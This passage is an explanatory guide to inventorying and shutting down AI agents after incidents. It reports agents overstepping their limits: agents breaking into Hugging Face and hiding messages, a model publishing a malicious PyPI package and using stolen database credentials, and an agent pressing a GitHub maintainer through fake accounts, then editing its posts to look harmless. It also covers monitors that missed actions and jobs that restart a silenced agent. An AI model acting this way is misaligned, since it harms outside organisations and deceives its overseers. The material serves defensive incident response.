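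Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A model is less likely to refuse to analyse the logs of an agent that only rented servers and wrote scripts, but those logs may still contain working keys, so the operator resetting the agent also has a good reason to analyse them in-house. Someone should also check the model's list against the original log entries, since a model can misread them.

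### What the reconstruction missed

The figure of 17,600 is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs and decoded most, but not all, of the agents' hidden messages.

Hugging Face also described the intruder as a single agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI helped arrange, examined the agents' side of the incident. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They shared stolen credentials and a staging sandbox, which probably made them hard to tell apart in Hugging Face's logs.

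In September, the Swarm traces researchers found a public list of links that held more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code, along with some of Hugging Face's keys. Hugging Face hadn't known about the list, but said it already had the same code. The links had been public for over two months, but the keys no longer worked because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

A log can also make it look as if an agent changed more than it did. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and an employee told Forlini that every destructive cloud request was a dry run, in which the cloud provider checks whether it would allow an action but doesn't carry it out. An investigator who counted each deletion request as a deletion would have marked resources as gone when they still existed.

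A search of what exists now can miss changes that have since disappeared. According to noze, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate lines of work). But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change its code, and that the branch was later gone. Both accounts can be right if the review covered only the commits and branches that still existed.

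### What Hugging Face revoked and rebuilt

By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access to the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew about and begun replacing others as a precaution, which was sensible because it was still assessing the damage. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

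Records also showed what Hugging Face could leave alone. According to noze, agents had read an internal database, but network flow logs, which record how much data passes between addresses, ruled out bulk copying. Hugging Face's published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, so nobody had altered them.

### Tracing an agent from one identity to the next

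The operator of an agent has an easier starting point than Hugging Face had, because it knows which identity it gave the agent. It can trace the rest from there:

```
identities = every account and credential the operator gave the agent
created    = an empty list

repeat:
    find each log line where one of these identities created something
    add the new item to created
    if the item is an account, a credential or anything else that can act,
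        add it to identities too
until a full pass finds nothing new

remaining = created, minus items that a later line shows were deleted
compare remaining with what exists now
```

Suppose an agent works in a cloud account under the session name `run-0412`. An invented log for that day contains eight lines:

| Line | Time | Identity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | `run-0412` | Created the bucket `charts` |
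| 2 | 10:05 | `run-0412` | Created the user `report-bot` |
| 3 | 10:06 | `run-0412` | Created an access key for `report-bot` |
| 4 | 10:09 | `dana` | Created the server `web-7` |
| 5 | 10:15 | `report-bot` | Created the server `worker-22`, which has its own role |
| 6 | 10:20 | `run-0412` | Deleted the bucket `charts` |
| 7 | 11:40 | `worker-22` | Created the database copy `sales-copy` |
| 8 | 11:45 | `worker-22` | Asked to delete `sales-copy`, as a dry run |

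The first pass searches for `run-0412` and finds the bucket, the user and the key. The user and the key can act, so they join the list of identities. The second pass finds that `report-bot` created `worker-22`, and the third finds that `worker-22` created `sales-copy`, a database copy. The copy can't act, so a fourth pass finds nothing new.

The operator then crosses off the bucket, which the agent deleted at 10:20. The database copy stays on the list because line 8 was only a dry run. Four items remain: `report-bot`, its key, `worker-22` and `sales-copy`. A search for `run-0412` alone would have missed the server and the database copy, which contains the company's sales data.

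Finally, the operator compares these four items with the account's current contents. The operator might find a disk that isn't on the list, because the cloud provider created it automatically with `worker-22`. If `worker-22` is missing, someone might have deleted it in a way the log doesn't cover, or the operator might be looking in the wrong region.

One pass through a complete log in exact time order would be enough to trace the agent's actions, because the log would show each credential or process being created before it was used. In practice, more than one pass may be needed, because entries come from several services and may arrive late, and search tools often look up one identity at a time. The operator should stop the agent and its scripts before searching, or they may keep adding entries during the search.

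The same search should cover changes to existing resources and settings, such as a firewall rule that the agent loosened, and credentials that the agent read but didn't create. If the agent took a signing key, the operator should also examine the activity of every account for which someone could have used the key to forge a token, because forged tokens have no creation entry in the logs.

### What AWS CloudTrail records by default

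In AWS, these log lines would come from CloudTrail, the service that records requests to an account. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, CloudTrail is on by default and keeps an unalterable history of the past 90 days. The history covers requests from the web console, the command line and programs.

The default history contains management events, which record actions on the resources themselves, such as creating a storage bucket, managing users and permissions, or changing network routes. Data events record actions on what is inside a resource, such as reading a file in a bucket. CloudTrail records data events only if the customer sets up a trail, which saves events to a storage bucket, and turns on data event logging for the relevant resources. AWS charges extra for data events.

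In the earlier sales chart example, the default history would show the agent creating the bucket and the access key, but it wouldn't show the agent uploading the charts or the reporting tool reading them. To find out later whether a stranger had used the key to download the charts, the operator would need data events from that time, which can't be recorded retrospectively.

The default history covers only 90 days, so if an operator resets an agent after four months, the agent's first month is missing. AWS notes that the history shows one region at a time, so the operator has to check every region the agent could have used. A trail can keep events for longer and combine regions. It should save them to a bucket in a separate account, so an agent with administrator rights can't delete them.

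CloudTrail records requests to AWS, not what happens inside a rented machine. It can show that an agent created a server, but not that the agent logged in and added a cron entry or created a login inside a database. The machine's own logs may show these actions. The operator should send those logs to another system as the machine writes them, because an agent with administrator rights can edit files such as the shell's command history.

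If the company in the website monitor example used AWS, CloudTrail would record the creation of the access key and the small server. It would also record the creation of the DNS record if the company managed its domain through AWS. It would not record the shell loop or the cron entry on the operator's own machine, or the webhook at the hosting service, so at least half of the six leftovers would be missing. GitHub, Google Cloud and other services have their own logs, which differ in what they cover and how far back they go.

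### How to tell an agent's actions from its user's

Line 4 of the invented log was easy to exclude because Dana had a separate identity. If the agent had been using Dana's login, the operator couldn't have told from the log which of them created `web-7`. The operator would have had to ask Dana, who might not remember. Deleting the server on a guess could have taken down the company's website.

The best solution is to give the agent its own role and start a separate session for each run. In AWS, the software that starts a session can give it a name, such as `run-0412`, which appears in the log entries for the session's requests. It can also set the source identity, a label that stays attached when the session assumes other roles. The operator's software should set both outside the agent, because an agent that starts its own sessions could choose a misleading name.

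These labels aren't attached to everything the agent creates. When a script on `worker-22` uses the server's role, CloudTrail records the script's actions under the server's ID, not under `run-0412`. The operator needs the tracing method to connect those actions to the run.

When an agent has to act for a particular person, for example to read their calendar, an OAuth token can name both the user and the agent if the service supports this and records both names. If the agent has to use the person's own login, the operator can still run it on a separate machine with its own network address. Many logs also include the name of the calling program, but this is weaker evidence because the caller can change it.

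Responders also need to be able to tell agents apart. Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same login to the package server, so the login alone couldn't show which run had left a message or created an account. With one credential per run, responders could have traced each message to its run.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic used a different kind of record, transcripts, to check whether its own models had reached the internet during security tests. A transcript contains the model's messages, its tool calls and the results those calls returned. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

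The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into outside organisations' systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed the activity themselves.

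Transcripts suited this search because Anthropic already had them, whereas the logs of the affected systems belonged to other organisations that it couldn't identify in advance. The transcripts also included the models' reasoning. In all four runs of one incident, this reasoning shows the model eventually recognising that its target was real, which an ordinary server log couldn't have shown. The transcripts also went back to the earliest incidents, in April, whereas by 23 July a 90-day log would have lost most of that month.

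A transcript doesn't show what a script did after the run ended, and a search of transcripts can miss an incident if the model misunderstood its situation. In one run, a model published a harmful package on a public registry that it believed was simulated, so a search for models that said they had reached the internet could have missed that run. Anthropic doesn't explain how it searched so many transcripts or estimate how many incidents it could have overlooked. It was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

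| Record | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own list | Names and purposes, within minutes | Anything it forgot, misunderstood or hid |
| Transcript | Commands and stated reasons, including on other companies' systems | What scripts did later, and whether the results still exist |
| Cloud audit log | Which identity created or deleted a resource | Actions inside machines, at other services or before the log begins |
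| Network log | Connections by the agent and its scripts | The purpose of a connection and usually its contents |
| List of what exists now | What still needs a decision | Who created it, and anything already deleted |

Anthropic accepts that it and its evaluation partner could also have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. The logs would have been a good check on the transcripts, because a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access should have no outside connections. Even one connection would have been worth investigating, regardless of how the model interpreted it.

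## Accounts, packages and data left on other organisations' systems

Anthropic could see from its transcripts what its models had done to other organisations' systems, but it couldn't undo it by itself. An operator can delete a server in its own cloud account at any time, but it usually needs another organisation's help to undo anything on that organisation's system, and some effects are permanent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that a shutdown stops only the activity the operator still controls. It can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information the agent has sent out.

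### What the operator can still do

Outside leftovers fall into four groups, depending on what the operator can do about them:

| What the operator can do | Ordinary example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it directly | A trial account the agent opened at a survey service with a company email address | The service's backups and billing records |
| Ask the host to delete it | A public software package, published from an account whose password nobody kept | Copies on every machine that installed it |
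| Warn the people affected | An email that gave 300 customers the wrong price | The email in their inboxes |
| Nothing | A non-refundable payment, or an order that a customer cancelled because of the email | The loss, which the operator can only compensate |

A leftover item can move down this table while the operator is still deciding what to do. If nobody has downloaded a leftover package, deleting it solves the problem. Once someone has downloaded it, that person also needs a warning. If the package has already sent their password to a stranger who has used the password, neither the deletion nor the warning can prevent the harm. The operator should therefore deal with public items first.

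If the agent opened a mailbox and used it to register at other services, the operator should close the mailbox last, because those services send their password resets there.

### A Python package that was public for an hour

In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was taking a security test when it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software. In its reasoning, the model described the registry as simulated. Anthropic has since concluded that this reasoning was biased, because the model had plenty of evidence that the registry was real.

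The model published three versions, and 15 outside systems installed the package. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware.

That was lucky, but it didn't prevent all harm. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to access the company's live database. Removing the package from PyPI did not invalidate those credentials. The company had to replace them, which it could do only once it knew they had been stolen.

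Anthropic identified the incident on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations in all three cases on Monday 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them and was still trying to contact the third. It later reported that it had notified everyone affected. The full delay is unknown because Anthropic hasn't given the upload date. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, uses the disclosure date instead.

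Ordinary users who install a malicious package have more work to do than a security company with a disposable sandbox. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415*, an advisory about an unrelated package that posed as Anthropic software, recommends treating the whole computer as compromised. It also recommends using a different computer to replace every password and key stored on the compromised one. Removing the package may not be enough, because it could have installed other programs.

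In another of the incidents, a model copied several hundred rows from a company's database and deleted some records. Anthropic could delete its own copy of the rows, but only the company could restore the deleted records, and only if it had a backup.

A late warning also makes the victim's investigation harder. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A victim that kept logs for only 90 days would by then have lost those from the incident.

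### Fake accounts and a pull request on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. An agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The agent then used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it.

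AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. This stopped the agents, but the pull request, the accounts and the messages were on other organisations' systems, so different people had to deal with them:

| Leftover | Who dealt with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request | The project's developer | Closed it without accepting the code |
| Accounts and other material on GitHub | GitHub and AISI | Removed what the agent had left behind |
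| Messages to real people | GitHub and AISI | Told the GitHub users whom the agent had contacted |

Sinan Can Demir, a student, helped the developer by spotting the malicious code and testing it in a sandbox, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful. Some of the messages carried harmful files, which AISI couldn't remove from the recipients' computers, so a warning was the main protection left.

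Suspending an account may not be final. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts and that the agent appealed. An operator should tell the host which accounts its agent created, so that the host doesn't restore one by mistake.

The accounts also weakened the separation between runs. One agent left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's package server had similarly connected separate runs, but OpenAI could take its own server offline, whereas AISI had to ask GitHub to act.

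### Outside storage used by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents left material with several hosts during the July break-in at Hugging Face. From 9 to 13 July they kept credentials, stolen data and attack files in a storage account that belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI began what it describes as a controlled process to preserve the publicly accessible files and then remove them.

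The account belonged to someone else, so emptying it would have been a mistake. In one case, an agent had added a tag (a name that points to a particular container image) to an existing repository. Someone had to separate the agents' additions from the owner's files, and the owner was best placed to do it.

The agents also took over a container that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. Modal confirmed that the agents had broken into only that customer's container, not its platform. The agents had connected the container to Hugging Face's private network. Modal or its customer could delete the container, but a full clean-up also required Hugging Face to remove it from the network. Agents had also used the container to send results to public text-sharing sites, each with its own host.

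Other material was in public datasets on Hugging Face. The agents used one dataset to pass commands and results. OpenAI calls it "then-public", so it is presumably no longer public. The agents also encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to another dataset. Hugging Face was both the victim and the host, so it could delete such datasets itself.

OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions removing files only from the storage account. It doesn't explain how anyone cleaned the container or the datasets, or what happened to a repository and a small web application that agents had put on Hugging Face in May. Some material remained public, including the list of links that the Swarm traces researchers found in September. Revoking the Hugging Face keys in that list was more reliable than trying to find and delete every copy.

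### Deleting quickly or keeping evidence

Deleting a public file quickly limits how many people can copy it. But the file may be the best record of what the agent took, and the host's logs may be the only record of who downloaded it. If OpenAI had deleted the files in the storage account without saving them, it would have lost the credentials that helped reveal its connection to the Hugging Face break-in.

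To stop public access without losing evidence, the operator can often ask the host to hide the item immediately, save it with its edit history and any download records, and delete it once investigators have a copy. Blocking access to malware or working passwords can't wait for the investigators, but they can copy a harmless test page before the host hides it.

The edit history matters because an agent may be able to rewrite its public posts. At AISI, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged the pull request. A saved copy of only the final page would have been misleading evidence.

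Transcripts kept as evidence can also become sensitive leftovers, because they may include passwords and customer records that the agent read. Anthropic published a transcript of the PyPI run, but in July it held back others to protect the organisations involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI and Anthropic shared the records of the GitHub incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. The evaluation group METR is also getting access for an independent review. This arrangement seems sensible, though an operator should also set a date for deleting the full copies.

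### Why the operator may have no right to log in

The transcript may contain the password the agent used, so the operator could often log in and delete the agent's files within minutes, but this is risky if the account belongs to someone else. Lowenstein, a law firm that compared the three disclosures, writes that US laws against unauthorised computer access may be relevant to parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. An operator who logged in again without the owner's permission could face the same legal question, even with good intentions. Logging in would also add entries to the owner's logs, making the agent's activity harder to trace.

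How to handle an account that the agent created depends on whose name it used. If the operator allowed the agent to register in the company's name, the operator can normally close the account. If the agent registered as a person it had invented, the account may break the host's rules. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions in the AISI test violated its terms of service. It's safer to report such an account and let the host decide what to do with it.

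### Preventing outside leftovers and paying for them

The most reliable remedy is to limit what an agent can do outside the operator's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that security tests run without internet access by default, and that someone verify this before each test. The prompt should also state what the agent may and may not touch.

Instructions alone are a weak limit because, unlike a network block, they depend on the model continuing to follow them. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run and added a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its input, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

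Limits make an agent less useful and a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but a list of approved download sites might have allowed this with less risk. Introducing the new limits also disrupted Anthropic's work, as it paused its outside security tests and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

If an agent needs to act on outside systems, the operator can delay the actions that are hard to reverse, for example by holding emails in an outbox and requiring someone's approval for payments and new packages. Lu proposes having several reviewers, human or AI, assess a risky action before it runs, and notes that this takes more computing, human effort and time. If an agent writes 200 emails a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 100 minutes a day. Reviewing only payments, publications and messages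 to new recipients would take much less time.

Automated checks take less effort, but their results vary. Anthropic tested a filter from Claude Code that examines actions before they run. It would have denied 66% of the model's actions in the PyPI run, but only 7% in another incident. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reviewers should therefore judge the action and its recipient separately from the agent's explanation.

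The operator can send warnings faster if it keeps a list of contacts. Its software can record each outside account, host and recipient as the agent uses them, along with the host's address for reporting abuse. This takes little work to build, but someone has to keep the list current and protect the personal details in it. A list made beforehand would still have missed the security company in the PyPI case, because the model had no information about the company when it published the package.

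When no other remedy is possible, the operator can compensate the people affected. Refunding a wrong charge is simple, but pricing the hours a volunteer spends examining malicious code, or private data that strangers have copied, is harder. The operator needs insurance or money set aside, and records good enough to show what its agent did. Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* reports that some brokers want a separate type of insurance for AI, much as cyber insurance split off from general liability cover two decades ago. A separate policy would add another premium and wouldn't recover the victim's data.

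## Checking that a stopped agent can no longer act

Nobody can recall a payment or an email once it is sent, so stopping an agent helps only if the stop takes effect before then. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six software frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled.

### Actions that take effect after a stop

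The six frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each one, Khan wrote small programs that used ordinary functions in place of a language model. The action was adding a line to an event log, which stood in for sending an email or making a payment. Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

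These tests left out the model, so its choices couldn't affect the results. For the same reason, the tests can't show how often working agents run into the problem.

Whether cancellation stopped the action depended on how the program ran the tool. A Python program can run a tool as a coroutine, a function that regularly hands control back to the main program, or on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. Python can stop a coroutine the next time it hands back control, but it has no safe way to interrupt a busy thread. Khan tried coroutines in three of the Python frameworks, and all three cancelled them in time. When the tool ran on a worker thread, the action took effect after the cancellation in all five frameworks.

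Suppose a tool on a worker thread takes three seconds to send an email, and the operator cancels after one. The times here are invented, but the sequence is the one Khan tested:

| Time | Main program | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Hands the email to the thread and waits | Starts work |
| 1.0 s | Receives the operator's cancellation | Keeps working |
| 1.1 s | Stops waiting and reports the run as cancelled | Keeps working, because nothing has told it to stop |
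| 3.0 s | Has moved on to other work | Sends the email |

The report at 1.1 seconds was true only of the main program. The thread resembles an orphaned process, but it runs inside the main program's process, so a list of processes would show nothing unusual. Killing that whole process before the three seconds were up would have stopped the email.

The frameworks differed more in how they handled deadlines:

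| Framework | Cancelled run | Run or tool that passed its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action took effect | Action took effect after the reported timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action took effect | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action took effect | Action took effect after the reported timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action took effect | No late action from coroutines; it refuses to set a deadline for other tools |
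| CrewAI | Action took effect | Action took effect, and only then did the program report the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Action took effect, even without a worker thread | Action took effect after the reported timeout |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no deadline setting for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan added a deadline from outside. The refusal in OpenAI's SDK is a good solution because developers learn about the problem while still writing the program. Khan also found that in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action could take effect while the run waited for a person's decision.

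Users have also reported the cancellation problem. In the frameworks' public bug trackers, Khan found a report of a LangGraph component that ignored cancellation and another of a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after it had been cancelled or had timed out.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform for long-running jobs. In Temporal, a running task receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, a regular message confirming that it is still working. A task that sent heartbeats stopped without acting, but the same task without heartbeats still acted after it was cancelled. Temporal's documentation explains this, so developers who read it can add heartbeats to slow tools.

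### A gate that refuses late actions

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that a tool has to ask for permission immediately before it acts. SoundGate is an example of a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect, which refuses actions resting on withdrawn authority. Each request contains the run's ID and a name for the action, such as `refund:1182`. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

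```
if the operator has cancelled the run:        refuse
else if the gate already released the action: refuse
else if a person has rejected the action:     refuse
else if the action needs approval:            hold it until someone decides
else:                                         release it
```

In the email example, the thread would request permission to send at 3.0 seconds, and the gate would deny it. The thread would have wasted three seconds of computing, but nobody would receive the email. If the gate had released the email just before the cancellation, the email would still go out.

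Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks, and it blocked the late actions in every test that had previously failed. In a separate test with 20 simulated customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes, typically with a delay of about a millisecond. This suggests that the gate doesn't interfere with ordinary work, though the sample was small and every change was approved automatically.

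If the gate is down, tools have to treat the lack of a response as a refusal. After Khan killed and restarted the gate in one test, it still refused actions from cancelled runs because it had saved the list of those runs to disk.

Like PORTICO, SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. The code that connects a tool is about 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that can change something. A forgotten tool acts without the gate's approval, and nobody notices. Khan therefore also used the Linux kernel to block all network connections from the tool's process except those to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error, which a developer will probably notice. In real use, another program would have to carry out the approved actions, because the restricted process can't reach the outside service.

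The gate is a good defence against leftover threads and processes inside the restricted environment, but it can't stop a cron job on another machine or a stranger with a copied key, because their actions wouldn't pass through it. The service that carries out those actions has to refuse them.

### Three successful checks and a late purchase

Zhu and Wang deal with authority that has spread across several services. They start from a case in which every usual check succeeds and the agent's work continues anyway. With invented details, it runs like this:

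1. At 14:00 an agent reserves ten servers at a cloud provider. It also puts a message in a queue, asking a shared worker program to confirm the purchase.
2. At 14:01 the operator cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation.
3. At 14:02 the operator revokes the agent's token, and the service that issued it confirms this.
4. At 14:03 the agent's process exits.
5. At 14:05 the worker reads the message and buys the servers, using its own login.

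All three confirmations were correct, but none covered the message the queue had accepted at 14:00. Revoking the agent's token made no difference because the worker didn't use it.

Zhu and Wang don't try to establish that everything has stopped. They ask whether the authority behind the agent's work can still cause a new action, and they call the state in which it can't "root-scoped quiescence". Their method uses six terms:

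- A **root** is a source of authority, such as a company's permission for an agent to buy servers for one project.
- An **epoch** is a numbered period of that authority. When the company moves from epoch 7 to epoch 8, permissions from epoch 7 are out of date.
- A **cut** is the permanent record that retires an epoch.
- A **carrier** is anything that can keep, pass on or use authority, such as a token, a child process, a queued message, a timer or a reservation.
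- A **fence** is, as above, a check where an action takes effect. Here it refuses actions that rest on the retired epoch.
- A **certificate** is a signed statement that no listed service will accept a new action under the retired epoch, and that someone has accounted for the relevant actions accepted earlier.

### From the cut to the certificate

The operator first records the cut, which retires epoch 7 and finalizes two lists: the services that the agent's authority could have reached, and the messages already sent under it. From then on, nobody can issue or widen a permission under epoch 7. The reservation and the queued message still work, because recording the cut doesn't change anything at the cloud provider.

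The operator's software then identifies every carrier that depends on epoch 7 and requests a fence from each service. If the cloud provider installs its fence at 14:04, it refuses the worker's attempt to confirm the purchase at 14:05. If the worker had confirmed it at 14:03, the purchase would stand, and the provider would issue a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the fence. Each service uses its own log to determine what came first, so the services' clocks don't have to be synchronized.

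The worker's own login is still valid, so the provider can refuse the order only if the worker sends the order's epoch number, 7, along with it.

Next, each service determines what happened to each of its carriers. A carrier may have ended, expired, been blocked by a fence, completed its action before the fence, or moved to another valid source of authority. The service then signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports.

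### Counting messages in transit

Reports from individual services can all be correct and still miss a message in transit between them. Suppose the queue sends a message to the worker's host at 14:04:01 and then reports that it is empty. The host reports at 14:04:02 that it has received nothing, and the message arrives a second later.

Zhu and Wang give each message a unique number. The verifier compares the list of messages sent before the cut with a list of their outcomes. Each message must have exactly one outcome: a listed carrier accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.

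The check would need to compare message numbers, because the totals can match while a message is still on its way. If a service sends messages 101 and 102, and the receiver counts message 101 twice because of a retry, both totals are two even though message 102 hasn't arrived.

### The three verdicts

The verifier reaches one of three verdicts, and only "quiescent" leads to a certificate:

| Verdict | When it applies | In the server purchase |
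|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and every carrier and message has an acceptable outcome | The provider refused the order and closed the reservation |
| Not quiescent | Evidence shows that something can still act, or that a service accepted an action after its fence | The message is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The provider hasn't replied |

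If one service has a live carrier and another hasn't replied, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem takes priority over a missing reply. A missing reply never counts as success, however long the operator waits. This is stricter than many clean-up scripts, which try a few times and then move on.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a certificate while the retired authority can still cause a new action at a listed service. The proof rests on nine assumptions, which come down to these conditions:

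- The list of services is complete, and every action that matters passes through one of them.
- Every permission, carrier and message has a record of the authority behind it.
- Every fence refuses all later actions under the retired epoch.
- Nobody can forge the records, and they survive a crash.
- A carrier that moves to another authority does so in a single step, without gaining any new powers.

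A complete list is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the agent rented a server that nobody knows about, the certificate doesn't cover it. Building the list requires the same search through audit logs as any other inventory.

Zhu and Wang need two more assumptions to prove that a certificate will eventually arrive. Roughly, the amount of unfinished work must be limited, and every service must eventually respond. If a service never responds, the operator gets no certificate rather than a false one.

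A certificate doesn't reverse actions that a service accepted before its fence took effect. If the worker bought the servers at 14:03, the company still has to cancel or pay for them.

The researchers also built the method as a program and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as expected. The most useful ones gave the same late action different treatment:

| What the program did | Late actions |
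|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in both cases |
| Recorded a cut but installed no fence | Accepted in the one case |
| Recorded a cut and installed a fence | Refused in both cases |
| Did the same, then restarted | Refused in the one case |
| Did the same while another process held old data | Refused in the one case |

In the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the action before the program intervened, so the fence caused the difference, not lucky timing. Two other cases were missing evidence, and both ended as "indeterminate".

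A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving the time a message was sent to after the cut. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time, so a simple check for tampering would have missed the changes. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces. These results are good signs that the program follows its design, but the researchers chose the cases and the alterations themselves.

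### Why a silent service can't be certified

Some services offer no way to list pending work, block it or confirm that it has ended. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can reliably certify such a service, because the operator sees the same thing whether the service has nothing left from the agent or has a delayed task that will act tomorrow.

A verifier should return "indeterminate" when the operator has no evidence showing whether a stopped agent's task still exists. Certifying that the agent can no longer act would be wrong if the task exists, while refusing to certify could be too cautious. More computing or a cleverer verifier wouldn't help, because neither would supply the missing evidence.

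The operator can still limit the damage by blocking actions at another point. For example, if a silent service can act only by charging a company card, cancelling the card stops future purchases. An expiry time also helps if it covers the pending work and the service reliably enforces it. It's best to check for these options before giving an agent access to the service.

### Shared work with another source of authority

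The worker in the server example may also serve another team, so the operator can't simply delete it.

Zhu and Wang solve this by recording which authority each piece of work actually uses. Suppose either the sales team or the support team can authorise a translation job, and the job started under sales. If the company retires the sales authority, the job may continue only after it switches to the support team's current authority. The switch needs a new permission check, and the job must remain the same job. Changing its label from "sales" to "support" isn't enough. If the job needed approval from both teams, it would have to stop.

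Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study which agents should lose access when someone withdraws one permission. They represent permissions as arrows leading from a trusted starting point, the root, to each agent. Their rule is:

```
agents to cut off = agents reachable from the root before the withdrawal
                    minus agents still reachable afterwards
```

Suppose the root authorises agents A and B, both of them authorise C, and C authorises D. If A withdraws its authorisation of C, C still has B's, so C and D should keep their access. A common method cuts off C and everything below it, which would wrongly stop both C and D.

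Now suppose that C's only permission comes from A, and that D runs at another company. If A withdraws its permission, C and D should both lose access, but a system that can track only its own company's agents will cut off C and miss D. Removing too much access interrupts legitimate work, but leaving an agent with access it shouldn't have is usually worse during a reset. Still, an operator who regularly breaks other teams' work may become reluctant to revoke anything.

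When withdrawing several permissions at once, the operator should calculate the result for the whole group. In the example where C has permissions from both A and B, withdrawing either one alone cuts off nobody. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and combines the results will therefore cut off nobody, even though C has lost both permissions. This method missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated group withdrawals.

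Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single permission:

| Method | Withdrawals with the right result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None in this test |
| Cut off everything below the agent | 35.7% | Stopped all 320 shared agents that still had another permission |
| Cut off only agents at the same company | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary |

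VERA's perfect score was guaranteed because the researchers used its rule to define the right result. The other two scores depend on workflows that the researchers designed. The test still shows that both errors can be common when agents share work.

VERA assumes that one valid permission is enough, so a company that requires two approvals needs a different rule. VERA also doesn't deal with work already under way. In the server example, it would correctly leave the shared worker with access, but the old message would still be in the queue, so the operator would also need a fence.

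### Jobs that start when an agent goes silent

Stopping an agent can also trigger new tasks. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Such a program can have an innocent purpose. An agent that watches a website might send a signal every five minutes and set up a job on another machine that starts a replacement if no signal arrives for 15 minutes. If the operator resets the agent at noon, the replacement could start at about 12:15.

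An operator who checked at 12:05 would find no replacement running. The operator therefore has to look for the trigger itself, both in monitoring services and on the agent's machine, and then keep checking for longer than the waiting period.

Lu's coordinated shutdown deals with this by recording what the agent starts, schedules or delegates as it works, and which permissions each task uses. The agent can't edit the record. At shutdown, a controller disables any job that would start if the agent went silent, then stops the agent. The controller also cancels running and pending tasks, turns off schedules, revokes access and disables saved instructions that could restart the work. If a service has to stay available, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.

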